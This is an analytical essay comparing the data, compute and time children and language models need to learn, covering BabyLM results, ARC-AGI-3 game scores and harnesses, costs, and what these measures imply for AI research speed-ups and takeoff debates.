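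Text is also easier to learn from than speech in some ways. It comes already divided into words and without background noise, while a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound. But a transcript leaves out tone of voice, pointing and the objects around the speaker.

Entries can also benefit from another model's much larger experience. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes the entry that ranked first in the multilingual track when they submitted it. They used a 3-billion-weight Qwen model to shorten the English training text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese, which raised the average score from 45.8 to 48.5. The Qwen model's output counted towards the word limit, but the far larger amount of text it had learned from did not. A parent who simplifies a sentence for a toddler also draws on decades of experience that we don't count as the toddler's. But the comparison no longer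 measures what a model could learn from 100 million words of ordinary text.

The child has the advantage in compute. The organisers' 120-million-weight GPT-BERT trained on about 1.6 billion tokens, which takes roughly 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. A brain equivalent to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second performs nearly 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 12 years, or over 300,000 times as much. Even on the low estimate for the brain, the factor is about 3,000. The challenge therefore gives the model about as many words as a child but far less compute per word. We don't know how well a model would do with as many words and as much compute as a child. In the 2025 round, entries to the text tracks that used more compute didn't clearly score higher, but all of them used far less than a brain does.

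The adults who set the human BLiMP score had also heard and read more than a 12-year-old. If some were well-read 20-year-olds, they had encountered up to four times as many words as the track allows. This extra exposure makes the three-point gap look smaller.

### Counting what a child sees

Children don't learn from words alone. In 2024 Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, estimated that a four-year-old has taken in far more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text. LeCun assumed 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second for 16,000 waking hours. That gives

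$$2 \times 10^{6} \times 10\ \text{bytes per second} \times 5.76 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

A training set of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each is 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, so the child has received 57 times as much data. Under the same assumptions, the factor at age 12 would be about 170.

LeCun's rate per fibre is much too high. Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea-pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through a million fibres. That is 10 bits a second per fibre, one-eighth of LeCun's 10 bytes. The two eyes also see mostly the same things, so the second eye might add 20% instead of doubling the total. The text total needs updating too, to 40 trillion tokens. A token is about four characters long, and each character of English carries roughly one bit of information that a good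 predictor couldn't have guessed, so we can count 4 bits per token.

| | LeCun's estimate, to age 4 | Corrected estimate, to age 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate from both eyes | 160 million bits a second | 12 million bits a second |
| Waking time | 58 million seconds | 200 million seconds |
| Visual data | 1,150 terabytes | 300 terabytes |
| Model's text | 20 terabytes | 20 terabytes |
| Child's surplus | 57 times | 15 times |

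So Llama 4 Scout was trained on hundreds of thousands of times as many words as a 12-year-old has encountered, but the child has received about 15 times as many bits. The ratio of bits depends heavily on how we count. It falls to about 4 if we count 2 bytes per token, as LeCun does, and rises to 40 if we use Llama 3.1's smaller training set and 4 bits per token.

The corrected estimate also treats the two sides unequally. It removes the predictable part of the text but leaves most of the repetition in what the child sees. A child who looks at the same kitchen wall for an hour receives many bits but learns very little. Compressing the visual data by another factor of 15 would eliminate the surplus. Many current models also learn from images and video, which the model's total omits.

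Counting in tokens gives another answer. Dwarkesh estimates that all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which is still far less than a model's training text. Treating each waking second as one picture of 300 tokens gives a similar number, 60 billion tokens for 200 million seconds. A picture token represents a whole patch of the image and so carries many more bits than a text token, which is why a child can receive more data than a model when we count bits but less when we count tokens.

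So far in BabyLM, adding pictures to the training text hasn't helped small models, although it should if sensory experience is easy to use. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry in the track for paired text and images beat the organisers' baselines. The organisers have since dropped it as a separate track. These results are only weak evidence against Frank's second explanation, because the track attracted few entries, the images were captioned photographs rather than a child's view of the world, and the organisers supplied them in a processed form that may have limited the models.

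These experiments have given little support to Frank's third explanation either. Bazin and colleagues find that training on speech to children has mixed effects on grammar scores, and the winner of the 10-million-word track in 2025 didn't use any such speech. A separate track that year let small models learn from a larger model's feedback, but none of its entries outperformed the best text-only ones. But a transcript of someone else's conversation isn't much like taking part in one, and a larger model's feedback may be a poor substitute for a parent's.

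### Blind and deafblind people

Dwarkesh and Byrnes both object to explaining human learning by the amount of sensory data. People born blind have the same general intelligence as everyone else, although they receive none of the visual data in the calculation above. Byrnes extends the argument to deafblind people. Dwarkesh adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than the 200 million language tokens estimated for hearing people, and still reach full general intelligence.

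How much less data a blind child gets depends on how much the other senses supply. Byrnes thinks that vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, but says the calculation is controversial. If he is right, the other senses give a 12-year-old at most about 3 terabytes, so a blind child gets at most about a seventh as many bits as the model gets from text, instead of 15 times as many. But if touch, hearing and the sense of where one's limbs are together supply as much as vision, a blind child still gets 15 times as many bits as the model.

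Another reply is that the senses overlap. A child can learn the shape of a cup by looking at it or by holding it, so a child without one of these senses can still learn it through the other. Blind people also learn a great deal about the visual world from sighted people's descriptions. On this view, a child needs some contact with the things words refer to, but not much. Frank's second explanation could then still be right, although a surplus of bits would matter little.

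The deafblind cases are harder to interpret. Helen Keller, the best-known example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Many people who are deafblind from birth have a condition that also affects other parts of the body, so we can't tell how much of any difficulty comes from missing data. Deaf children who can't hear speech and aren't exposed to sign language in their early years often have lasting trouble with grammar. Those who grow up with fluent signers usually don't, so early exposure to language they can perceive seems to be what matters.

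Blind and deaf children also explore, choose what to pay attention to and ask questions when they don't understand. A model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next. If children learn more from experiences they choose, that could explain some of the human advantage without children needing to take in many bits of data. This advantage would come partly from how children learn, and equalising the amount of data wouldn't remove it.

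The objection does show that children don't need a normal amount of visual data to develop normal intelligence. We therefore can't argue that the extra sensory data children receive makes up for their learning from fewer words than language models do.

### Learning words from one child's view

Some researchers record what a child sees instead of estimating it. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on video from a camera that one child wore on the head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They used 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking time over that period, and transcripts of what people said in it, about 37,500 utterances.

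The network turns a video frame into one list of numbers and an utterance into another. Training makes the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less alike if they didn't. If people tend to say "ball" when a ball is in view, the lists for the word and the picture gradually become similar.

The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four frames from the child's recordings, only one of which showed what the word named. It chose correctly about 62% of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored about 67%. When the researchers trained the network on utterances matched with the wrong frames, its score fell almost to chance, so it had learned from words and objects appearing together.

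CLIP had around 10,000 times as many pairs of pictures and text, but the test put it at a disadvantage because the frames came from the child's own surroundings, which the smaller network had seen repeatedly. On clean photographs of unfamiliar examples, the smaller network averaged only about 35% over 64 words. It had also received written words instead of sound. A two-year-old can usually recognise a new cup or dog easily, so 61 hours gave the network the beginnings of word meaning but not a child's ability to generalise.

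Orhan and Lake (2024), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks on 200 hours of video from one child, without any language. The best networks reached, on average, about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) adds 493 hours of sharper video from children aged six months to five years. Models improved as they trained on more of this video, but they still did worse than models trained on carefully chosen pictures and text, especially at vision.

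These networks had only a small sample of a child's experience, since 493 hours is about six weeks of waking life. If they had matched children, that would have been strong evidence that ordinary learning methods are enough. Their failure to match children is weaker evidence that those methods are not enough, because nobody has recorded a whole childhood to train them on.

### Grammar, word meaning and general knowledge

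For grammar, the gap between models and children is modest by age 12. Models trained on 100 million words, or more than a billion counting repeats, have come close to adult scores on BLiMP. Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first BabyLM round that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. BLiMP is also a limited test. Bazin and colleagues cite the argument that a model only has to prefer one of two sentences, while people can judge a sentence on its own.

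The gap is probably wider for younger children. Most four- and five-year-olds, who have heard perhaps 8 to 35 million words, can add a regular ending to a word they have never heard. Charpentier and colleagues had models form the past tense of invented verbs and compared their choices with people's. The models began to improve only after 10 to 50 million words of training. Current entries trained on 10 million words score about 70% on BLiMP, which is also well below adults.

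A simple learning method can connect some names to visible objects using a tiny part of one child's experience. The evidence doesn't extend to words such as "because", "promise" or "yesterday", whose meanings a camera can't show. We also can't calculate the ratio of the experience a network needs to the experience a child needs, because nobody has found how much recorded experience a network needs to match a two-year-old's vocabulary.

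Small models do worst on general knowledge and reasoning. BabyLM models score only a little above chance (50%) on a test of whether they can use context to judge everyday facts about the world. In another test, models read a description of objects moving between boxes and must say what is in one of them. The leading 10-million-word entries in September 2026 scored 17% to 29% on this test, while chance is 20% with the five answers in the 2025 version. They scored 36% to 41% on a test of physical common sense, where chance is 37.5%. Charpentier and colleagues highlight a study in which models trained on 100 million words were well short of children at recognising when a speaker is being unhelpful or irrelevant.

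Frank gives learning the rules of a new board game as an example of what children can do after hearing relatively little language. A language model would need in-context learning for that, and Charpentier and colleagues couldn't get it to work reliably at BabyLM's scale. They cite evidence that a mechanism it depends on develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is about 20 to 160 times as many words as a 12-year-old has heard. A model needs more than this mechanism, so this is a minimum for the training methods in that study. Models trained on tens of trillions of tokens can learn a simple game from its rules and have learned far more facts than any child. For this kind of skill, the gap in words is therefore somewhere between about 20 times and a million times, and the upper figure mostly reflects how much text was available.

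## A worked comparison: language models and people learning unfamiliar games

Language models need far more words than children to learn a language, but that is weak evidence of how fast a trained model learns something new. ARC-AGI-3 measures this with a set of video games that come without instructions. François Chollet thinks of intelligence as efficient learning, and ARC Prize, a nonprofit he co-founded, built the games to put that idea into practice. When the games came out in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

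### What the games are like

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design of the games. Each game uses a 64 by 64 grid and up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Players know which controls are available but have to work out what each one does and what the goal is. In one game, black pieces move together with their mirror images, and the player has to cover all the yellow targets.

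Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far.

ARC-AGI-3's designers let the games draw only on core knowledge about objects, geometry, simple physics and agents with goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Dubey and colleagues hid such clues from human players, while ARC-AGI-3 leaves them out for both people and AI systems.

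There are 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for a competition.

### Scoring a level

The score compares an AI system's actions with a human baseline. If people needed $h$ actions for a level and the system needed $a$, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Suppose the baseline is 40 actions. A system that takes 50 actions scores (40/50)², or 0.64, and one that takes 80 actions scores 0.25. A system that takes 30 actions would score 1.78, but the cap reduces this to 1.15. An unfinished level scores zero.

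The *ARC-AGI-3* paper prints the formula with the cap inside the square, which would allow scores up to 1.32. But the paper's own text and ARC Prize's official documentation both limit a level's score to 1.15. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the official scoring software in *VISTA* and also put the cap outside the square, so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice and so on:

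$$\text{game score} = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of levels and $k$ is the number the system finished. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so a system that finishes only the first five can score at most 15/21, or 71%. The overall score is the average over all games.

Very efficient play on some levels can make up for slow play on another. If a system earns 1.15 on the first five levels and 0.64 on the last, its weighted average is (15 × 1.15 + 6 × 0.64)/21, just over 1, so it scores 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* instead describes 100% as matching or beating the human baseline on every level.

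### The people behind the baseline

The human data comes from 486 members of the public who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games in a San Francisco testing centre. The separate report on human performance gives a lower number, 458 people. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Staff asked them to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. The median length was 7.4 minutes for all attempts and 8.1 minutes for attempts in which the person finished the game.

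About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. That's reasonable for a test of whether AI systems can do what people can. But it excludes games that machines could solve easily and people can't solve, so the choice of tasks favours people.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who finished it. If the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle results. The original baseline was stricter because it used the second-best person's number of actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the switch to 14 April, when the cap also rose from 1 to 1.15. ARC Prize had found that a lucky early choice could decide who set the record on a level. A player could also beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still score below 100%. The two changes raised scores by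 about half a percentage point at the time.

Both versions leave out everyone who got stuck. On the public games, people finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half succeeded. In one game, bp35, only two of 14 people reached the end, so the baseline for its last level depends entirely on those two.

The forum user momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning the designers chose the measure to get the result. That seems too harsh, since the rules are public and the games are solvable. But the criticism of the baseline is right, because "100% solvable" means at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs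 that the average tester would score 48%.

A model that scores 40% is therefore close to the average tester, although it looks far behind people on the official scale. Likewise, a model that beats the baseline is doing better than a typical person. The time limit also lowered the human average, since some testers who ran out of time might have finished eventually.

### From under 1% to nearly 100%

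The table gives official scores on the semi-private games. A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and inputs, and the standard harness is the same for every company's models.

| Model | Date | Score with the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
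| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% for Astra with a "provider adapter", a harness that uses OpenAI's memory features. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

Scores have risen further since then. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that ARC Prize scored GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also from November, reports a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard harness.

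ARC Prize had expected AI systems to still need many more actions than people, even when they could finish the games. Programs that search by brute force still did, but the best language models tended either to fail or, once they had understood a game, to play it about as efficiently as people. Astra wrote itself notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

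### What the harness contributes

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July started a dispute about how much of the result came from the model. The standard harness showed Sol its past moves and brief notes, but discarded its private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

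ARC Prize chose a minimal harness to give every model the same conditions and to keep people from building knowledge of the games into the software. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an early experiment that illustrates the second concern. With a harness that researchers had developed on three public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that a harness made for the test is not allowed, but general settings available to all of a company's customers are fair. ARC Prize now reports results with both harnesses.

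The choice of harness made an even bigger difference for Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum effort on the standard harness. Constantin also criticises the widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol's 7.8% in two months.

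Han and colleagues added features to Sol's harness one at a time to see how much each contributed on the public games:

| Feature added | Score |
|---|---|
| Pictures of the game instead of grids of numbers | 47% |
| More actions and more time per game | 52% |
| One continuous conversation, with summaries when it gets too long | 66% |
| Two files for notes | 70% |
| A complete record of past pictures, which the model can search and enlarge | 94% |
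| Exact colours of chosen pixels | 99% |

The official score of 13.3% isn't directly comparable with the first row, because Han and colleagues ran Sol through different software. Pictures may not explain much of that jump. Sol did about as well when the team replaced them with number grids in the complete harness, although it needed more than twice as many tokens.

The first four rows mostly give the model things people already had: a view of the screen, enough time to finish and a memory of their earlier thinking. The last two go further, since people in the study couldn't replay earlier moves or measure pixels. Astra's provider adapter comes closest to the human conditions. It lets the model remember its reasoning but gives it no special tools for the games. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter result seems fairer for comparing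 models with people.

### Thinking doesn't count as an action

ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game, so a model can do any amount of reasoning between moves without losing points. This action count is a good measure of experience and a reasonable one of risk, but it hardly captures compute, although the *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that it covers data, time, compute and risk.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the model writes a program that imitates the game, checks it against every move so far and searches for a solution inside it. On one game level, the search expanded 2,496 positions to find a 15-step plan without taking any action in the real game. If the real game then does something the program didn't predict, the harness stops the plan and the model revises its program. With this harness, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games, compared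 with 58.7% in Anthropic's ordinary coding software.

Such a search is imagined practice, like the games some Atari programs play inside a world model. People also plan ahead, but they can't check thousands of positions without making mistakes.

The people in the study also had little reason to save actions. Thinking took time, a key press took almost none, and they earned the $5 bonus for finishing a game, however many moves they used. The baselines for the public games total 685 actions per game on average. If a typical successful attempt at them lasted 8.1 minutes, people made a move about every 0.7 seconds. Some did restart levels they had already solved to solve them more efficiently, but most would probably have used fewer actions if each one had cost them money.

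The official test gives models no information about how they are scored, but Han and colleagues told theirs to finish "with as few game actions as possible". With their harness, Claude Opus 5 finished all 25 public games in 57.4% fewer actions than the human baseline, and some of that difference may come from the instruction.

### The price of a game

Models took fewer actions than people, but cost more. The table divides ARC Prize's cost for each Astra run by the 55 semi-private games.

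| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Cost per game | Provider adapter: score | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |

More reasoning usually reduced the total compute used in a run. The model has to process its input again for each move, so a few extra minutes of reasoning can lower the total if they save enough moves. Turning down the reasoning effort to limit compute would have increased it and led to a worse score.

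A person attempted about nine games per session. Dividing the fee by nine and adding an allowance for bonuses gives $15 to $20 per attempt, so Astra's best run with each harness cost about 17 to 32 times as much. But people often failed, and if they finished 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each finished game cost $35 to $42. Astra with the adapter cost 8 to 10 times that.

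The estimated human cost per attempt may be too low. The study's totals give about six recorded attempts per person instead of nine, which would raise that cost by about half. The study didn't count attempts of 30 actions or fewer, which may explain the difference.

These prices include different things. The participant's fee pays mostly for time and willingness to come to the testing centre, while ARC Prize calculates Astra's cost from retail prices, which include the company's profit. Neither figure includes the cost of training the model or raising the person, although the company can spread training costs over many users.

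The gap is far larger when only energy is compared. ARC Prize estimates that a participant's brain used about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game. Astra's best run cost $342 per game. In the earlier estimate for a training run, electricity cost about a twentieth as much as renting the chips. If electricity also made up a twentieth of Astra's cost, each game took about 170 kilowatt-hours at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 50,000 times as much energy as the brain used. The true ratio is probably lower, since retail prices cover more than chip rental.

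### Hours on the clock

People also seem to take less time, at least in a single game. According to Han and colleagues, the official test allowed a model 12 hours per game, and many of Sol's runs ended because they reached the time or action limit. Staff stopped people after half an hour.

Even a model that uses few actions would have to act quickly to match a person's time. In Han and colleagues' full harness, Sol used about 365 actions per game. To finish in 8.1 minutes, it would have to act every 1.3 seconds. But it processed an average of 84,000 tokens per action, including tokens it reread, so it almost certainly took much longer. Keeping a model's reasoning also saves time. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the adapter was about 3.7 times faster in elapsed time.

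A laboratory can run all 55 ARC games in parallel, but it can't split one attempt among many copies, because each move depends on the result of the last one. In chess, by contrast, AlphaZero could play thousands of games at once.

A slow model would also be at a disadvantage in games that keep moving while it thinks. Han and colleagues tested Sol on AI GameStore, a set of browser games whose official procedure pauses play while the model thinks. Sol beat the median of the human participants, who had two minutes per game and no pauses.

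Models do better on a much longer task when speed is measured by elapsed time. MazeBench is a three-dimensional puzzle world with 256 rooms and 100 gems, where players have to work out how lifts, bridges and icy floors behave. Zeng and colleagues let Astra explore it for 36 hours with the Schema harness.

| | GPT-6 Astra with Schema | The 50 best human players |
|---|---|---|
| Playing time | 36 hours | 37.2 hours on average |
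| Actions | 27,819 | 65,876 on average |
| Gems collected | 33 | 29 (median) |
| Rooms visited | 139 | 137 (median) |

Astra made slightly more progress than these people in about the same number of hours, with fewer than half as many actions. The comparison sets a high bar for Astra because the people are the top 50 on a public leaderboard. Counting only hours of play also understates Astra's lead in elapsed time, since Astra can play for 36 hours without a break, while someone who plays two hours a day needs almost three weeks to play that long.

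### What the models had already practised

People and models start with different prior knowledge, even though the games are limited to core knowledge. Models have read a great deal about games, puzzles and search algorithms, and many of the people had presumably played video games for years. The bigger worry is that companies may have trained their models on very similar games.

ARC Prize suspects that this happened with its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning, although its instructions mentioned neither the code nor the test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how a company could go further by having a model invent millions of similar tasks, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, nearly four times the previous record, but Anthropic didn't explain the jump. The Decoder's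 *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes.

Zeng and colleagues list when each model's training data ends. The data for Opus 5 ends in May 2026 and for GPT-6 Astra in April, both after the public games came out. But the data for GPT-5.6 Sol ends in February and for Claude Fable 5 in January, and both models reached about 99% on the public games with a good harness. They could have seen the three games ARC Prize previewed in 2025, but probably not the other 22. So models can do very well on games they haven't seen. The dates don't rule out practice on invented games of the same kind, though, and Han and colleagues say they can't rule out that the training data included the public games.

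Comparing public and private scores could help show whether models had trained on the public games. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, and Opus 5 scored 40.7% and 30.2%. Training on the public games could explain these gaps, but so could the public games being easier. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says they are easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy says they are harder, so the gaps are difficult to interpret.

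Astra is unlikely to have scored 99.9% by memorising particular games. The score came from the semi-private games, and ARC Prize requires companies not to keep data from those tests, although it accepts that some could leak over time.

Results on a different kind of game also suggest a more general ability. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, consists of text games in which players must discover hidden rules about strings of letters, numbers and symbols. Zeng and colleagues report that Opus 5, whose training data ends three months before the benchmark's release, won 71.4% of the 70 games and 40% of the hardest 20. At least one person solved each game on a first attempt, but this again reflects the best people rather than typical ones. Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with a basic harness at maximum effort, and all 21 with Schema.

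If a laboratory did train its model on thousands of invented puzzle games, the result would still be worth knowing. But we should then compare the model with a person who has played puzzle games for years, and describe the result as how fast an experienced player learns one more game. Most of the model's experience would already be part of its prior knowledge, and the few hundred actions would cover only the new game.

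### Learning on the job

Learning one game is a short test, but until recently models were also worse than people at improving over a series of games. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang et al., 2025) found that eight people got better at Twenty Questions faster than language models from 2024 did. That is a very small sample, and the models are now far out of date.

MazeBench gives a better idea of what current models can do. After about 2,600 actions, Astra learned that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops them. About 25,000 actions later, it used the rule to plan a 38-move route through an ice maze it hadn't seen before, and every move turned out as predicted. In between, the software summarised and cleared the model's working memory at least 20 times, but Astra kept the rule by writing it into its program.

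This is like an employee keeping good notes. The model's weights didn't change, so a new copy would have the information about the ice only if someone gave it the program.

These results are compatible with Dwarkesh's argument that models need masses of expert-written training data for each new professional skill, though the two seem to conflict. A model can learn an unfamiliar game quickly and still need expensive training to do an accountant's job well.

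One reason is that the games give unusually clear feedback. The rules never change, each action has a visible result, and the player knows when a level is complete. The model can therefore test an idea immediately and get a reliable result. In many jobs, it takes months to find out whether a decision was good, and even then the cause may be unclear. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models work best where they already have knowledge of the subject and can check their answers exactly, and that collecting the knowledge and building the checks is expensive. Astra has since shown that a model can do without much knowledge of a particular game, but the games still provide the exact checks.

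Companies use expert data to make every copy of a model competent from its first minute on the job, which usually means changing the weights, whereas a model playing an ARC game only has to learn enough to finish that game. An accountant's knowledge is also much larger than the rules of a small puzzle, and a lot of it may not be written down anywhere the model can read it.

The slow, expensive training may be part of the reason that models learn new games so quickly. If they practise on many tasks with checkable answers, they could pick up general habits such as testing one idea at a time and keeping track of what they have ruled out. Evolution and childhood similarly prepare a person to learn a game in eight minutes. This explanation of the models' speed would also fit the official scores, which rose from 0.5% to 62.7% as companies released newly trained models, not because one model kept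 playing.

To test Dwarkesh's claim directly, researchers could give a model a job it hasn't trained for, with the documents, colleagues and feedback that a new employee gets, and count how many tasks it takes to reach the employee's standard. If the model needed about as many as the employee, companies would be paying for expert data mainly so that each copy wouldn't have to learn on the job. If it needed far more, or never reached that standard, its speed at learning games would depend on conditions that most jobs don't offer.

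## What each measure implies about recursive improvement and takeoff

AI research is the job that matters most for forecasts of takeoff, because AI systems that did it well could speed up the development of their successors. How much they would speed it up depends on what limits research. A measure of learning speed is therefore relevant to takeoff only if it counts the resource that limits AI research.

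Suppose a research cycle has two parts, thinking (including reading, planning and coding) and running experiments, and each takes half the time. An AI system then does the thinking 100 times faster, while the experiments take as long as before. The new cycle takes

$$\frac{0.5}{100} + 0.5 = 0.505$$

of the original time, so research goes 1/0.505, or 1.98, times faster. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law.

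| Change to the cycle | Speed-up of the whole cycle |
|---|---|
| Thinking 100 times faster | 1.98 times |
| Thinking takes no time at all | 2 times |
| Experiments twice as fast | 1.33 times |
| Thinking 100 times faster and experiments twice as fast | 3.92 times |

Once thinking is this fast, speeding it up further gains almost nothing, while doubling the speed of experiments nearly doubles the speed of research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, has applied similar reasoning to Anthropic. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit.

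The equal split is only an illustration, but compute for experiments does seem scarce. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), compute limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and their compute allocation fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, so researchers evidently had other uses for it.

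### AlphaGo Zero and the debate about takeoff

The best-known argument from elapsed time is about AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the best human Go players within three days of self-play. Years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson had debated whether one AI system could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. They called this "foom", and MIRI published their exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

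Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (MIRI, October 2017) treats the program as evidence for fast takeoff. AlphaGo Zero did without centuries of human Go knowledge, used a simpler design than its predecessor and played better, whereas Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and many specialised components to matter more than a system's basic design. DeepMind also didn't need a market of other companies to supply the parts. In about two years, Go programs went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them, without any program improving its own design. Yudkowsky concludes that progress could look like foom even before recursive improvement begins.

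Hanson replied that the debate was about how fast one system could grow relative to everyone else, across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Simple, general tools have long beaten people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo Zero was a good new tool, but argued that most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and that one more simple tool is little evidence that this will change.

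Hanson had also estimated that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries. That now looks much too slow. One broad approach, pretraining on text followed by reinforcement learning, has produced models that write software, solve mathematical problems and learn unfamiliar games. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about the importance of simple, general methods.

Hanson's picture fits other parts of the record better. Dwarkesh describes hundreds of experts producing examples for each new skill, much like the specialised suppliers Hanson expected. Dwarkesh also cites an Epoch AI estimate that freely available models trail the best commercial ones by only about four months. So far, no laboratory has pulled far ahead of all the others.

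Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system with known rules. He pointed out that people had the same rules and still took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. Anyone who thinks the real world is different has to assume that its facts are hard to learn even for a very fast thinker. This is a reasonable assumption for at least some facts in AI research. AlphaGo Zero could test a move in seconds by playing on from it, but a laboratory may have to wait months for a training run to find out whether a new training method works at full scale.

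The three days measure how long a finished method took to learn Go. The two years are more relevant to takeoff because they measure how quickly people improved the method. That pace suggests that research can go very fast if a well-equipped team can test its ideas cheaply, but it doesn't show how much faster research would go if AI did it.

### Time spent on research tasks

More recent studies compare people and AI systems on research itself. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at seven machine learning research tasks. They gave the same tasks to AI agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

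With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, divided among several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but they gained much less from extra time. The two-hour result alone would suggest that AI systems were already far better at research than people.

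Those models are long out of date. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warned that these abilities are getting harder to measure. A follow-up that month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looks at real work instead of test tasks. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

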